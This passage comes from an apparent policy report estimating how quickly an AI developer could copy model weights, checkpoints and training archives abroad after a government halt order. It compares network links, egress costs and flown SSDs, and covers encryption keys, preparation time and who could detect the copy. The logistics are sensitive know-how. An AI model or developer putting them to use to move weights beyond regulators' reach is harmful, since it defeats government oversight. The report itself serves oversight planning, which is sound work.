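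The alternative is to lease a circuit all the way to the foreign site. Carriers commonly need one to three months to deliver an international circuit at 10 or 100 Gbps if they have spare capacity at both ends, and longer if they have to lay new fibre. Some network companies sell virtual circuits that a customer can switch on within minutes, but only between buildings they already serve.

Even organisations that plan years ahead can face late delivery of network links. WLCG's *DC24 Network Activities & Results* (2024) reports that just before the 2024 physics trial, two new 400 Gbps transatlantic links were late and the only existing one had failed, though engineers restored it in time. Japan's academic network began operating its 400 Gbps lines to the United States and Europe in April 2025, according to NII, so speeds that a large company can now buy were still new to a national research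 network then.

A developer ordered to halt within a week would therefore probably not get a new 100 Gbps circuit in time. The links it already has matter much more, and officials could ask for a list of them before an emergency.

Copying one frontier model would use only a small share of a submarine cable's capacity. Google's Dunant cable between Virginia and France, which opened in 2021, has a design capacity of 250 terabits per second, so a transfer at 100 Gbps would use 0.04% of it. JUNO, a newer cable between Japan and California, has a design capacity of 350 terabits per second. On an older cable with a design capacity of 40 terabits per second, a 400 Gbps transfer would use 1%. The owners have already sold or reserved much of this capacity, so a buyer may have to wait.

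Some developers, or their parent companies, own part of this infrastructure. Google owns Dunant outright, and Meta and Microsoft helped pay for another transatlantic cable, MAREA. These companies could probably send a checkpoint at several hundred gigabits per second by delaying their own less urgent traffic. They mostly do not publish the capacity of links between particular sites.

In late 2025 Microsoft described a dedicated network connecting its AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same training job. Such links carry far more than 400 Gbps, but most of those that companies have described are within one country. Copying a checkpoint over a similar link across an ocean would take negligible time.

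### What the copy costs

Cloud companies charge for egress, the data that leave their network or move between regions. In 2025, Amazon's list price for sending data from its US regions to the internet was 9 cents per GB for the first 10 TB in a month, 8.5 cents for the next 40 TB, 7 cents for the next 100 TB and 5 cents after that. For a 39 TB checkpoint, the bill is:

10,000 GB × $0.09 + 29,000 GB × $0.085 = $3,365

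For 5 PB, it is:

10,000 × $0.09 + 40,000 × $0.085 + 100,000 × $0.07 + 4,850,000 × $0.05 = $253,800

Copying between Amazon's own regions was cheaper, at about 2 cents per GB from most US regions.

| Load | To the internet | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 TB | $140 | $31 |
| 39 TB | $3,400 | $780 |
| 140 TB | $10,600 | $2,800 |
| 1 PB | $53,800 | $20,000 |
| 5 PB | $254,000 | $100,000 |

Large customers negotiate discounts, so these are upper estimates unless prices have risen since. Since 2024, the three big cloud companies have also waived the egress fee for customers who apply and leave their service altogether. A developer that stores its files in its own data center pays no egress fee and needs only the link. Amazon charged about $22.50 an hour for a 100 Gbps port, or roughly $2,500 for the 4.6 days needed to copy 5 PB, not including the cost of the circuit connected to the port.

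Even the largest transfer bill is small compared with the cost of training. At an assumed $2 per GPU per hour, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs costs $480,000 a day. Sending 5 PB to the internet at list price therefore costs about as much as 13 hours of computing on that cluster, and sending the 39 TB checkpoint costs about as much as 10 minutes.

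## How long does it take to ship the data on drives?

The other way to move the files is to copy them onto drives and fly the drives to the other country. The flight takes as long for one terabyte as for thousands, so shipping suits large loads. How large a load has to be for shipping to be faster than sending the files over the network depends on the developer's network link, and on how long it takes to fill the drives, get them through customs and read them at the far end.

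### Filling and reading the drives

The largest solid-state drives (SSDs, which store data in flash memory chips) hold 245.76 TB. Micron began shipping its model on 5 May 2026, according to StorageReview's *Micron 6600 ION 245TB SSD Review*. HotHardware credits KIOXIA with reaching this size first, in 2025. Both companies sell a version in the 2.5-inch format, which fits most servers and is roughly the size of a thick phone.

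Both drives write at up to 3 GB per second. HotHardware gives 13 GB per second for reading Micron's drive, and KIOXIA gives 12 for its own. With Micron's figures, a full drive takes:

245,760 GB ÷ 3 GB per second = 81,920 seconds = 22.8 hours to fill

245,760 GB ÷ 13 GB per second = 18,905 seconds = 5.3 hours to read

Writing is slower because each memory cell in these drives stores four bits. To write a cell, the drive has to adjust the cell's charge in small steps to one of sixteen levels, while reading takes only a few measurements.

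In StorageReview's tests, the drive came close to its advertised speeds. It wrote at 2.84 GB per second and read at 12.7, so filling it would take about 24 hours and reading it all back 5.4. Writing to a used drive was slower. StorageReview wrote simulated training checkpoints of 1,636 GB each in three passes, each of which nearly filled the drive. A checkpoint took 581 seconds on average in the first pass and 968 in the third, probably because the drive had to clear old data while it wrote. At the slower speed, 1.7 GB per second, filling the drive would take 40 hours. Erasing a used drive first normally restores most of its speed.

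Drives work in parallel, so a larger load needs more drives but hardly more time. One petabyte fits on five drives and 5 PB on 21, which would all fit in one of the 24-slot servers that KIOXIA describes as typical. To fill 21 drives at once, the source must supply 63 GB per second, which is within the range of 50 to 200 GB per second that Lockwood found for the storage of AI clusters. An archive that can supply only 1.5 GB per second, like the one at Lawrence Livermore, would need 39 days to release 5 PB, whether the data went onto drives or over a network. Flying drives therefore helps when the long-distance link, rather than the archive, is the slowest part of the copy.

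The destination's storage can also be the slowest part. Together, 21 drives can supply 273 GB per second, more than the fastest cluster in Lockwood's survey could write. At 50 GB per second, copying 5 PB into the site's own storage would take 28 hours instead of 5.3. The site could avoid that copy by installing the drives in its servers and training directly from them.

Smaller drives can be much faster. In the same tests, a 61.44 TB drive from Micron wrote at 10.5 GB per second and read at 14, so it would take 1.6 hours to fill and 1.2 to read. For 1 PB, a developer would need 17 of these drives and a source that could supply almost 180 GB per second. Copying the data onto and off the drives would then take about three hours instead of 28, and almost all of the delay would be travel.

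Future drives may take longer to fill. Downing (2026) reports in *Enterprise SSD roadmaps examined* that 512 TB drives are due in 2027. If they still write at 3 GB per second, filling one would take 47 hours.

### From the first byte written to the last byte read

Door-to-door time runs from the first byte written to a drive to the last byte read at the destination. For a full 245 TB drive, the steps are:

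| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 22.8 hours | 3 GB per second |
| Verify before departure | 0 to 5.3 hours | Depends on whether the developer reads the drive back |
| Fly | 24 hours | Assumption, including travel to and from the airports |
| Clear customs and reach the data center | 24 hours | Assumption |
| Read | 5.3 hours | 13 GB per second |
| Total | 76 to 81 hours | |

The developer can wait to compare checksums until the drive is read at the destination. Reading each drive back before it leaves adds 5.3 hours, but it would catch a faulty drive while replacing it takes hours rather than days.

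The 48 hours for travel and customs is an assumption. An engineer who carries the drives on a direct flight without delays could arrive in less than a day. Freight that waits for customs paperwork could take a week or more.

A partly filled drive takes less time to write and read. The times in the next table are for each reference load spread evenly over the fewest drives that can hold it. They include 48 hours for travel and customs but not the read-back. The last column gives the link speed at which a network copy would take the same time.

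| Load | Drives | Write | Read | Door to door | Equivalent link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 TB (compact weights) | 1 | 9 minutes | 2 minutes | 48 hours | 0.07 Gbps |
| 39 TB (checkpoint, 2.8 trillion parameters) | 1 | 3.6 hours | 50 minutes | 52 hours | 1.7 Gbps |
| 140 TB (checkpoint, 10 trillion parameters) | 1 | 13 hours | 3 hours | 64 hours | 4.9 Gbps |
| 1 PB (data archive) | 5 | 18.5 hours | 4.3 hours | 71 hours | 31 Gbps |
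| 5 PB (larger data archive) | 21 | 22 hours | 5.1 hours | 75 hours | 148 Gbps |

The load in the bottom row is 3,200 times the load in the top row, but it takes only about 50% longer to ship door to door. A week's notice would be enough to ship any of these loads, even with a delay of three or four days at customs.

### The load at which drives win

The break-even size is the load that takes equally long by either method. A network copy of S gigabytes over a link of L gigabits per second takes 8S/L seconds. If shipping takes T seconds door to door, the two are equal when:

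S = L × T ÷ 8

With T at 76 hours, or 273,600 seconds, a 1 Gbps link gives:

1 × 273,600 ÷ 8 = 34,200 GB, or 34 TB

The break-even size is proportional to the link speed, so it is 342 TB at 10 Gbps and 3.4 PB at 100 Gbps. It also rises with the travel time, which is the least certain part of the estimate. The table below adds the 28 hours of writing and reading to three possible travel times.

| Sustained link speed | 24 hours of travel | 48 hours of travel | 7 days of travel |
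|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 23 TB | 34 TB | 88 TB |
| 10 Gbps | 234 TB | 342 TB | 882 TB |
| 100 Gbps | 2.3 PB | 3.4 PB | 8.8 PB |
| 400 Gbps | 9.4 PB | 13.7 PB | 35 PB |

These figures are for full drives, which slightly favours the network for small loads. With one partly filled drive and 48 hours of travel, the break-even size at 1 Gbps falls from 34 to 23 TB.

At a sustained 10 Gbps, both checkpoints would arrive sooner over the network and both data archives sooner by plane. At 100 Gbps, only the 5 PB archive would arrive sooner by plane, in 75 hours instead of 111. If a 100 Gbps line averages 80 Gbps, the two methods take equally long for 2.7 PB. At 400 Gbps, the network is faster for every reference load.

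A network copy delivers files continuously, so the foreign site can start using the first ones within minutes, and an order that cuts the link halfway through still leaves half the data abroad. Drives deliver nothing until they arrive, so the foreign site gets no data if officials stop the shipment on the way.

### Hard disks, prices and supply

Hard disks, which store data on spinning magnetic platters, cost much less per terabyte. KIOXIA compares its 245 TB drive with eight 30 TB hard disks, which together read and write at about 2.2 GB per second. One disk therefore reads or writes about 0.275 GB per second, so it takes about 30 hours to fill and another 30 to read.

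| | 245 TB SSDs | 30 TB hard disks |
|---|---|---|
| Drives for 1 PB | 5 | 34 |
| Drives for 5 PB | 21 | 167 |
| Time to fill one | 22.8 hours | 30.3 hours |
| Time to read one | 5.3 hours | 30.3 hours |
| Door to door, with 48 hours of travel | 76 hours | 109 hours |
| Price per TB, third quarter of 2026 | about $603 | about $41 |
| Price of the drives for 1 PB | about $740,000 | about $41,000 |
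| Price of the drives for 5 PB | about $3.1 million | about $203,000 |

Hard disks add about a day and a half to the trip, mostly because they are slow to read at the destination. They are also heavier, at about 700 grams each. The 167 disks needed to hold 5 PB weigh nearly 120 kg before packing, so they would probably go as freight.

The prices come from an index by the storage company VDURA, reproduced in StorageReview's *Enterprise SSD Prices Run at 6.5x Last Year*. The index lists a 30 TB four-bit SSD at $18,080 and a 30 TB hard disk at $1,216. It has no price for a 245 TB drive, so the table assumes the 30 TB SSD's price per terabyte. A year earlier that SSD cost $2,768, and at that rate drives for 5 PB would have cost about $476,000.

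VDURA sells systems that combine flash with hard disks, so it benefits if flash looks expensive. Other reporting suggests a smaller rise, with Sozinov saying in *SSD prices explode by 303 % in a year* that contract prices for some drives have roughly quadrupled. If large SSDs rose by that much, the drives for 5 PB would cost about $1.9 million, still several times Amazon's list price of $254,000 for sending the same data to the internet. However, the drives keep most of their value, and the foreign site could use them as ordinary storage.

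A developer in a hurry may not be able to buy hard disks. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reports that supply is sold out through 2027. Kundu, in *Data centers are now hoarding SSDs as hard drive supplies dry up*, cites a Taiwanese trade publication for delivery times of more than two years, which have pushed AI companies towards SSDs. Seagate makes 44 TB hard disks but ships them in volume to only two large cloud companies. Tom's Hardware guesses in *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers* that they run at about 300 MB per second, so filling one would take about 41 hours.

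Officials should not count on the drive shortage to stop or slow a large AI developer, which already owns many drives. A common eight-GPU server contains about 30 TB of SSDs, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs has roughly 38 PB, more than seven times the largest reference load.

### Encryption and the key

Many data center drives can encrypt everything they store. According to KIOXIA, a self-encrypting drive encrypts data as it is written and decrypts it as it is read, using a password-protected key. Micron offers this option on its 245 TB model. A chip inside the drive does the encryption, so it barely affects the copying time. Software can instead encrypt the files before writing them to the drive.

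The password or key is only a few dozen bytes long, so a developer can wait until the drives arrive and then send it over a network in a fraction of a second. Anyone who steals the drives on the way cannot read the data. Companies protect valuable data this way for ordinary commercial reasons, because whoever found an unencrypted drive could use the weights on it.

Sending the key last also gives a government one more chance to enforce its order, because nobody can use the files abroad until someone at the foreign site has the key. As with encrypted weights on foreign servers, an order to withhold the key works only if nobody abroad already has it. Officials who arrive after the drives have left would therefore need to ask who has the key as well as where the drives are.

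### What loss or damage costs

The drives hold copies, so no data is lost if one goes missing. At the index's price per terabyte, replacing a 245 TB drive costs about $148,000. Sending another copy of its data by air takes up to 76 hours. Sending it over a network takes 55 hours at 10 Gbps or 5.5 hours at 100 Gbps, so a developer with a fast link would use the network.

A developer can protect against the loss of one drive by adding a spare that stores parity, values calculated from the data on all the others. If any one drive fails, the site can rebuild its contents from the remaining drives and the parity. For 5 PB, this means 22 drives instead of 21. Parity does not help if the airline loses the whole bag. The developer would then lose about $3 million of hardware at current prices and have to make a second trip.

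Drive failures should be rare. Micron rates its drive at an average of 2.5 million hours between failures. Twenty-one drives running for 76 hours add up to about 1,600 hours of use, so the chance that any of them fails is about 1 in 1,600. That rating is for drives in a data center, not in a suitcase, though SSDs tolerate knocks better than hard disks, which have moving parts.

Small errors are more likely. Micron specifies fewer than one unreadable sector (a block of at most a few kilobytes) for every 10¹⁷ bits read. A 5 PB load is 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, so the expected number of unreadable sectors is at most 0.4. A missing sector in a large text collection would not affect training. If the sector were in a checkpoint, staff at the site would see a mismatched checksum and request that file again.

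A long delay could do more damage. KIOXIA specifies that its drives retain data for three months without power. The figure normally describes a drive at the end of its life, so a new drive should keep its data longer. A week at customs is harmless, but if officials hold the drives for a year, some of the data may be unreadable.

### Four engineers and sixty drives

The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, June 2025) describes the best-known case of a company flying training data abroad. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives contained spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. US export controls restrict the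 sale of such chips to China.

These trips took months to plan, according to people involved. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks optimizing the data and adjusting the training program before they left, because they knew major changes would be hard once the data were abroad. They chose to fly because they expected a transfer over the internet to take months. The company had used the same data center in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. For the 2025 project, it registered a Malaysian company at the data center's request.

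At the data center, the engineers loaded the data into the servers. By June they had returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. Sending 500 GB at 1 Gbps would take a little over an hour, so they did not need to carry the results by plane. The data sent out can be a hundred or more times larger than the model brought back.

Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that Malaysian law does not treat servers with AI chips as controlled goods.

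Accounts differ widely on how much data the engineers carried. Huang and Lin write that the drives "contained 80 terabytes", which most naturally means all sixty together, or about 1.3 TB per drive. Mint's reprint of the article, *Chinese AI firms ship hard drives abroad to dodge chip curbs*, has the same sentence. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reports 80 TB per drive, or 4.8 PB in total, and TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem* repeats that total. Zuhair's *After smuggling chips, Chinese engineers now sneak hard drives into Malaysia* gives a combined capacity of more than 80 TB.

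The drives on sale at the time make 4.8 PB very unlikely. Seagate (2025) announced in January 2025 that it was sending samples of a 36 TB hard disk to selected customers, and that its disks of up to 32 TB were moving into volume production. Sixty of the 36 TB disks would hold less than 2.2 PB. Only SSDs could have stored 80 TB each, but the article calls the drives hard drives. Solidigm (2024) had announced a 122.88 TB SSD in November 2024, which it called the highest-capacity drive of its kind. ServeTheHome expected the first version to become available in the first quarter of 2025 and advised anyone who wanted drives in that quarter to order immediately. TechRadar's *World's largest SSD is on sale for almost $12,400* later listed a price of $12,399, or about $744,000 for sixty. The company would have had to get sixty of these SSDs within weeks of their release.

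The 80 TB reading also has a weakness, because three of the largest hard disks could have held that much. The engineers may have used ordinary 2 TB portable drives, carried more than one copy, or split the data so that many servers could read it at once. Each of these explanations seems more plausible than sixty drives of 80 TB each.

The expected internet transfer time is a weaker test. If "months" meant two, or 60 days, the company was assuming a speed of:

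80 TB × 8 ÷ 5,184,000 seconds = 123 million bits per second

4.8 PB × 8 ÷ 5,184,000 seconds = 7.4 Gbps

An ordinary internet connection across a border could plausibly run at 123 Mbps, and a good dedicated line at 7.4 Gbps. Flying the drives would have been quicker in either case. For 80 TB, flying would also have been quicker than using any link slower than about 2.3 Gbps, assuming the same 76 hours door to door.

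If 80 TB is right, the load was about twice the size of the checkpoint of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model and far smaller than either data archive. A 100 Gbps link would have carried it in under two hours. Fang and colleagues estimated that the transfer would take under a week at that speed. Sending 4.8 PB would take 4.4 days, so they seem to have relied on the larger figure. The case shows that a company with a slow connection may find flying drives easier even for tens of terabytes, but it is not evidence that anyone has flown petabytes of training data abroad.

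### Why Amazon stopped shipping data

Cloud companies used to ship data for their customers regularly. The largest vehicle was the Snowmobile, a 45-foot container on a truck that Amazon introduced in 2016. It held 100 PB on hard disks and loaded data at 1 terabit per second (1,000 Gbps), so filling it took about ten days, according to TechRadar's *AWS retires Snowmobile data in a lorry scheme*. It also needed 350 kW of power and a secure place to park. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS retires Snowmobile truck-based data transfer service* puts the cost of a full truck at about $500,000 a month.

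Amazon ended Snowmobile on 14 March 2024, according to *Services in Full Shutdown*, a list from its cloud division, AWS. A spokesperson told TechRadar that newer services had made moving data faster and easier. The one customer that journalists identified, the satellite company Maxar, moved more than 100 PB by Snowmobile in 2017 but has since uploaded its images over the internet, according to heise online's *Moving 100 petabytes to the cloud by truck*.

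The break-even formula helps explain the decision. Suppose that emptying the truck took as long as filling it, a little over nine days at full speed, and that driving it to its destination took three days. The whole process would take about 21.5 days, so the truck would beat a 10 Gbps link for loads above 2.3 PB, but a 100 Gbps link only for loads above 23 PB. Few customers have that much to move at once. Newer drives also fit the same data into less space. Micron estimates that one rack with 720 of its 245 TB drives would hold 176.9 PB, more than the truck's whole container.

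Amazon's smaller shipping service, Snowball Edge, lasted longer. Amazon sent the customer a rugged storage box, the customer filled it and sent it back, and Amazon copied the contents into its cloud. The newest version holds 210 TB and accepts 1.5 GB per second, so filling it takes about 39 hours. AWS says a customer could move 2 PB a month this way, equivalent to a link that averages about 6 Gbps. AWS also says one task in DataSync, its online copying service, can use a full 10 Gbps. That would move 3.2 PB in a month, so a customer with a good connection had little reason to order a box.

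Amazon closed the service to new customers on 7 November 2025, saying that network speeds had risen sharply and that customers "strongly prefer online migrations". Existing customers can still order the boxes, but Amazon recommends them only for the rare cases where bandwidth is limited or a connection is unreliable. It refers other customers to partner companies that ship data, such as Seagate and Tsecond, or to its Data Transfer Terminals, buildings where customers can upload data from their own drives.

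A developer with its own drives and its own staff on a flight could move 5 PB in about three days. At Amazon's figure of 2 PB a month, the same load would take about two and a half months, but that figure is a poor guide to the fastest possible shipment. Amazon's boxes made a round trip through a delivery service, and its customers were mostly companies moving old files with no deadline.

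## How long does the whole copy take from decision to usable files?

The transfer times so far start with the first byte copied. Before that, a developer has to choose the files, find them and get permission to send them. After the transfer, the foreign site has to check the files, decrypt them and load them onto its chips. The whole copy runs from the decision until the foreign cluster can read the files, so it doesn't include tuning the cluster to train at full speed.

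### Finding the files and getting approval

A checkpoint is easy to find, because the training software saves each one in a known folder. Archives are harder to gather, since old crawls, image collections and software environments may be on several storage systems run by different teams. To copy the climate archive from Lawrence Livermore in 2022, Lacinski and colleagues worked from lists of several thousand folders and divided the job into 4,582 transfers.

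Google Cloud's *Transfer your large datasets*, a guide for companies, says the owners of the data, legal advisers and a security administrator should approve a transfer. It warns that assembling a team, planning and testing "can take as much time as the transfer itself". A few executives at an AI company could probably approve a copy in one meeting. But if an order to halt forbids the copy, the legal advisers may refuse to approve it, and a company that follows their advice will not send anything.

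### How long large moves took to prepare

In planned moves, preparation usually lasts longer than the transfer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) moved its archive of about 507 PB from Reading in England to Bologna in Italy in 2022. According to ECMWF, lorries carried almost 30,000 tapes and the equipment to read them. GÉANT's *A new Supercomputer that predicts weather patterns and anomalies* says the member states chose Bologna in June 2017, though much of the time in between presumably went into the new data center.

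*Automated weather data services deployed in Bologna* (Denvil, Smart and colleagues) describes three trials of the changeover, the first on 5 April 2022 and the last a week long. The real move began on 8 September, five months after the first trial, and the whole archive was readable in Bologna 64 days later. ECMWF's *Transition plan* had expected the move to take 28 days, but it took 57 even counted from 15 September, when the permanent systems in Bologna took over.

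Emergencies shorten preparation a great deal. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian banks could not legally process their data in a foreign cloud. The central bank gave permission on 8 March. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, says it then moved 3,500 servers, more than 270 applications and over 4 PB of data in less than 45 days, a project that would normally take at least a year and a half. AWS, which received the data, says it took less than 43 days.

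Mariusz Kaczmarek, the bank's chief operating officer, estimates in *That was absolutely a world record*, an interview on the Ukrainian technology site DOU, that the whole project would take two to three years in peacetime. Choosing a cloud, getting approvals and arranging the money would take six to eight months before the move started, he says. To move quickly, the bank did less testing. On the Saturday before Easter, two attempts to switch systems failed and some customers could not make payments.

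A developer copying model files would have an easier job than PrivatBank, which had to keep its applications running while it moved them. But the bank had its regulator's support, which a developer under an order to halt would lack.

Equipment can arrive quickly too. According to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*, company staff discussed storage boxes with Ukrainian officials on Thursday 24 February, the day of the invasion, and the first boxes reached Ukraine by early Sunday. By the fourth month of the war, Ukrainian organisations had moved more than 10 PB to Amazon's cloud, an average of roughly 8 to 10 Gbps. The Los Angeles Times article *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) reports that much of the data went over secure networks, while the boxes carried back up to 80 TB of encrypted data each.

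The Chinese developer that flew its data to Malaysia in 2025 spent more than eight weeks preparing, which included adjusting the training program. An AI developer would probably need between a few hours and eight weeks, depending on how much data it sends and how much it has prepared in advance.

### Opening a checkpoint on a different cluster

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so training software cuts its grids of numbers into blocks, called shards, and spreads them over many chips. The software often saves a checkpoint as the same shards. A foreign cluster with fewer chips, or with the same number arranged differently, needs shards of a different shape, and converting the checkpoint to that shape is called resharding.

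ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used to reshard checkpoints with separate scripts. A job downloaded the checkpoint, cut it into new blocks and uploaded the result, and training could not start until the job finished. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took 31 minutes on average when a training run resumed. Engineers also had to adapt the scripts for each new situation.

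ByteCheckpoint, the system that replaced the scripts, reshards while loading. It saves an index that records which part of which grid each block contains and where the block is stored. Each chip in the new cluster uses the index to find the numbers it needs. The foreign site therefore needs both the blocks and this tiny index.

Wan and colleagues tested the system on a 70-billion-parameter model. Loading the weights and optimizer state took 62 seconds when the run moved from 2,400 GPUs to 4,800, and 54 seconds in the other direction. Including the data loader's state raised these times to 401 and 116 seconds. The data loader tracks the run's place in the training data and holds text waiting to be used.

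Resharding is also routine. ByteDance counted almost 35,000 cases in six months, about 190 a day, mostly to test models or start post-training.

Google's checkpoint software, Orbax, works in a similar way. *Orbax* (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how the shape of the saved blocks affects the amount of data each chip reads. Suppose 64 chips save a grid as 16 rows of 4 blocks, and 64 chips abroad each need a thin strip across the grid's full width. Each strip crosses four blocks but uses only a quarter of each, so each chip reads four times as much data as it needs. Saving the blocks in smaller pieces avoids this. For a 70-billion-parameter model moving between two layouts of 128 chips, smaller pieces cut the loading time from 45 seconds to 13, slightly less than the 16 seconds needed when the layout stayed the same.

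Orbax loaded a 405-billion-parameter model in a median of 117 seconds. That test used 64 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each, or 2.56 TB in total, which is too little for the model's full 32-bit training state. The result is therefore better evidence of how long it takes to load weights than of how long it takes to resume training.

For a frontier checkpoint, the speed of the foreign site's storage probably matters most. At 50 to 200 GB per second, the range Lockwood found in AI clusters, reading takes 3 to 13 minutes for 39 TB and 12 to 47 minutes for 140 TB. Starting the training software adds a little time. *DynaTrain* (2026), a paper on changing a run's layout without restarting it, reports that startup took nearly 30 seconds on 32 GPUs, mostly to set up communication between them. Larger clusters can have worse problems. When ByteDance saved checkpoints from 8,960 GPUs, the communication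 software sometimes stopped responding or ran out of memory, which had not happened in small trials.

A site that uses different training software may have to convert the checkpoint first. Orbax is built for JAX, Google's framework, and Gaffney and colleagues say that incompatibility with PyTorch, the main alternative, is still a challenge. Converting 140 TB means reading and writing all of it, which takes about an hour and a half at 50 GB per second. Engineers would also need time to write and test the conversion script. Cloudflare, which sells cloud storage, describes a smoother case: a training job paused on Oracle's cloud and resumed on different GPUs at Amazon from a checkpoint in shared storage.

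Opening a checkpoint should therefore take about 15 minutes if both sites use the same software, and perhaps a day if something goes wrong. Checking and decrypting the files adds little time if the software does both as they arrive. Rereading 1.14 PB afterwards to check it would take about 6 hours at 50 GB per second.

### Four scenarios

The scenarios cover four loads: compact weights alone, a 39 TB checkpoint with 60 TB of tokenized text, a 140 TB checkpoint with 1 PB of mixed data, and a 5 PB archive at a site without a fast link. The table gives copying times only, from the first byte copied to the last byte readable abroad.

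For the first three loads, the low estimate assumes a link that averages 100 Gbps and the high estimate one that averages 10 Gbps. For the archive, the estimates assume 10 Gbps and 1 Gbps. Each drive holds 245 TB, and travel takes 24 hours in the low estimate and seven days in the high one. The mixed option sends the checkpoint over the network and the data by air.

| Load | Network | Drives | Mix |
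|---|---|---|---|
| Compact weights (1.56 TB) | 2–21 minutes | 1–7 days | No data to fly |
| 39 TB checkpoint, 60 TB of text | 2.2–22 hours | 1.5–7.5 days | 1.3–7.3 days |
| 140 TB checkpoint, 1 PB of data | 25 hours–10.6 days | 2.1–8.1 days | 1.9–7.9 days |
| 5 PB archive, no fast link | 46–463 days | 2.1–46 days | Same as drives |

The weights always arrive sooner over the network than on drives, and so do the smaller checkpoint and its text, which total 99 TB. Even if the drives traveled for just 24 hours, they would deliver those 99 TB sooner only if the network link were slower than about 6 Gbps.

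For the larger checkpoint with 1 PB of data, the network is faster at 100 Gbps. At 10 Gbps it is usually better to send the checkpoint over the network and the data by plane, because the checkpoint then arrives after 31 hours and does not have to wait for the plane. CloudFerro, a contractor that moved part of ECMWF's cloud service, also combined network and physical transport. It copied 3.5 PB to Warsaw remotely, later moved the hardware to Bologna and then updated the data there.

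A site that wants to resume training does not need all the data on the first day. If a run takes 90 days to read 1 PB, it reads about 11 TB a day, which a link averaging just over 1 Gbps can deliver. For 60 TB of text, about 60 Mbps is enough. So the site could resume soon after the checkpoint arrived and receive the rest of the data during training, if the files came in the order the run reads them.

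For the 5 PB archive, the high estimate for drives also assumes storage as slow as Livermore's, so filling the drives takes 39 days, followed by a week of travel. If a developer with a 1 Gbps link also wanted to send a 39 TB checkpoint, it would not help to send the checkpoint over the link and the archive on drives, because the checkpoint would take 3.6 days over the link and could arrive on a drive in just over a day. The drives would also normally arrive before a newly leased 100 Gbps circuit was ready.

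The next table adds the time for preparation, checking and opening to the fastest copy time for each load. No developer has published how long preparing such a copy takes, so the preparation times are judgments. The shortest assume that staff know where the files are and that executives approve the copy at once. The eight weeks for the archive come from the Malaysian case.

| Load | Preparation | Fastest copy | Checking and opening | Total | Longest step |
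|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact weights | 1 hour–2 days | 2–21 minutes | 15 minutes–1 day | 1.3 hours–3 days | Approval |
| 39 TB checkpoint, 60 TB of text | 6 hours–5 days | 2.2–22 hours | 15 minutes–1 day | 8.5 hours–7 days | Preparation |
| 140 TB checkpoint, 1 PB of data | 1 day–2 weeks | 25 hours–7.9 days | 15 minutes–1 day | 2.1–23 days | Copying (low), preparation (high) |
| 5 PB archive, no fast link | 2 days–8 weeks | 2.1–46 days | Up to 1 day | 4.1–103 days | Copying (low), preparation (high) |

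A developer that had prepared could finish any of these copies within a week of deciding to start. An unprepared one could send the weights in that time, and might just manage to send the smaller checkpoint with its text. The high totals are probably somewhat overestimated, because they assume that each step starts only after the previous one ends. One team could send the checkpoint while another was still gathering the archive.

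### Which assumption changes the answer most

The third load is the most useful to test because it includes both a large checkpoint and a large amount of data. The baseline is one day of preparation, a 100 Gbps link, storage that can keep up with the link, and no files already abroad. Each row changes one of these assumptions. Where the developer uses drives, travel takes 48 hours.

| Change | Total time |
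|---|---|
| None | 2.1 days |
| Link averages 400 Gbps | 1.3 days |
| Link averages 10 Gbps | 11.6 days by network, 4.1 days by drives |
| Archive storage supplies only 1.5 GB per second | 8.7 days |
| 60 TB of text instead of 1 PB of data | 1.2 days |
| All the data already abroad, but no checkpoint | 1.1 days |
| Preparation takes two weeks | 15 days |
| Data and a daily checkpoint already abroad | Under 1 hour |

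Advance copies make the largest difference to the total time. If the developer already sends its data and a daily checkpoint abroad, the only remaining step is to open the files. The approvals took place when the copying began, so they add no delay. An official who assumed the copy would take two days would therefore overestimate the time by a factor of about 50.

Longer preparation causes the largest delay. Preparation time is also the hardest part to estimate, because a company that expects an order can prepare before it arrives. PrivatBank's experience suggests that a company under pressure can cut months of preparation to weeks, and an AI project has fewer systems to move than a bank.

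Slow storage causes a longer delay than a slow link, because shipping the data on drives avoids the link. Reading 1 PB at 1.5 GB per second takes 7.7 days whether the data then travel over the link or on drives. Writing speed can also be the limit, as it was in SLAC's 2017 petabyte test.

Real archive copies may also run well below the link's speed when the files are small. GuruSquad's *5 petabytes in 3 weeks* describes a Hollywood studio that copied 5 PB, in more than 750 million files, between two buildings over a 100 Gbps link. At full speed the copy would have taken 4.6 days, but it took three weeks, an average of about 22 Gbps. Distance can't explain the difference. GuruSquad sells the copying software and presents three weeks as a success, so other tools may well be slower.

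The amount of data matters much more on a slow link. Sending 60 TB of text instead of 1 PB of mixed data saves less than a day at 100 Gbps but almost nine days at 10 Gbps.

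## Who would notice the copy, and would they notice in time?

Several organisations handle the files or the traffic during a copy, and each can see part of it. Whether a government finds out in time depends on which of them have to report what they see, and on who is copying. A thief has to get past the developer's security team, which has a strong reason to raise the alarm. If the developer orders the copy, the same security alerts may go off, but the people who respond to them work for the developer. A government that wants to know about such a copy needs its own source, such as an operator's logs, an inspector or a legal duty to report.

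| Observer | Can see | Cannot see | Has to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | Access to the weights; traffic leaving its systems | Copies made outside its systems | Its managers; in some places a regulator, after a theft |
| Cloud or data center operator | Volume and destination of traffic, or at least power, visitors and circuits | Encrypted contents | Its customer; the government on legal demand |
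| Carrier | Both ends of a link, its capacity, often the volume | Encrypted contents | The government on legal demand |
| Signals intelligence agency | Traffic on the cables it monitors | Encrypted contents; other cables | Its own government |
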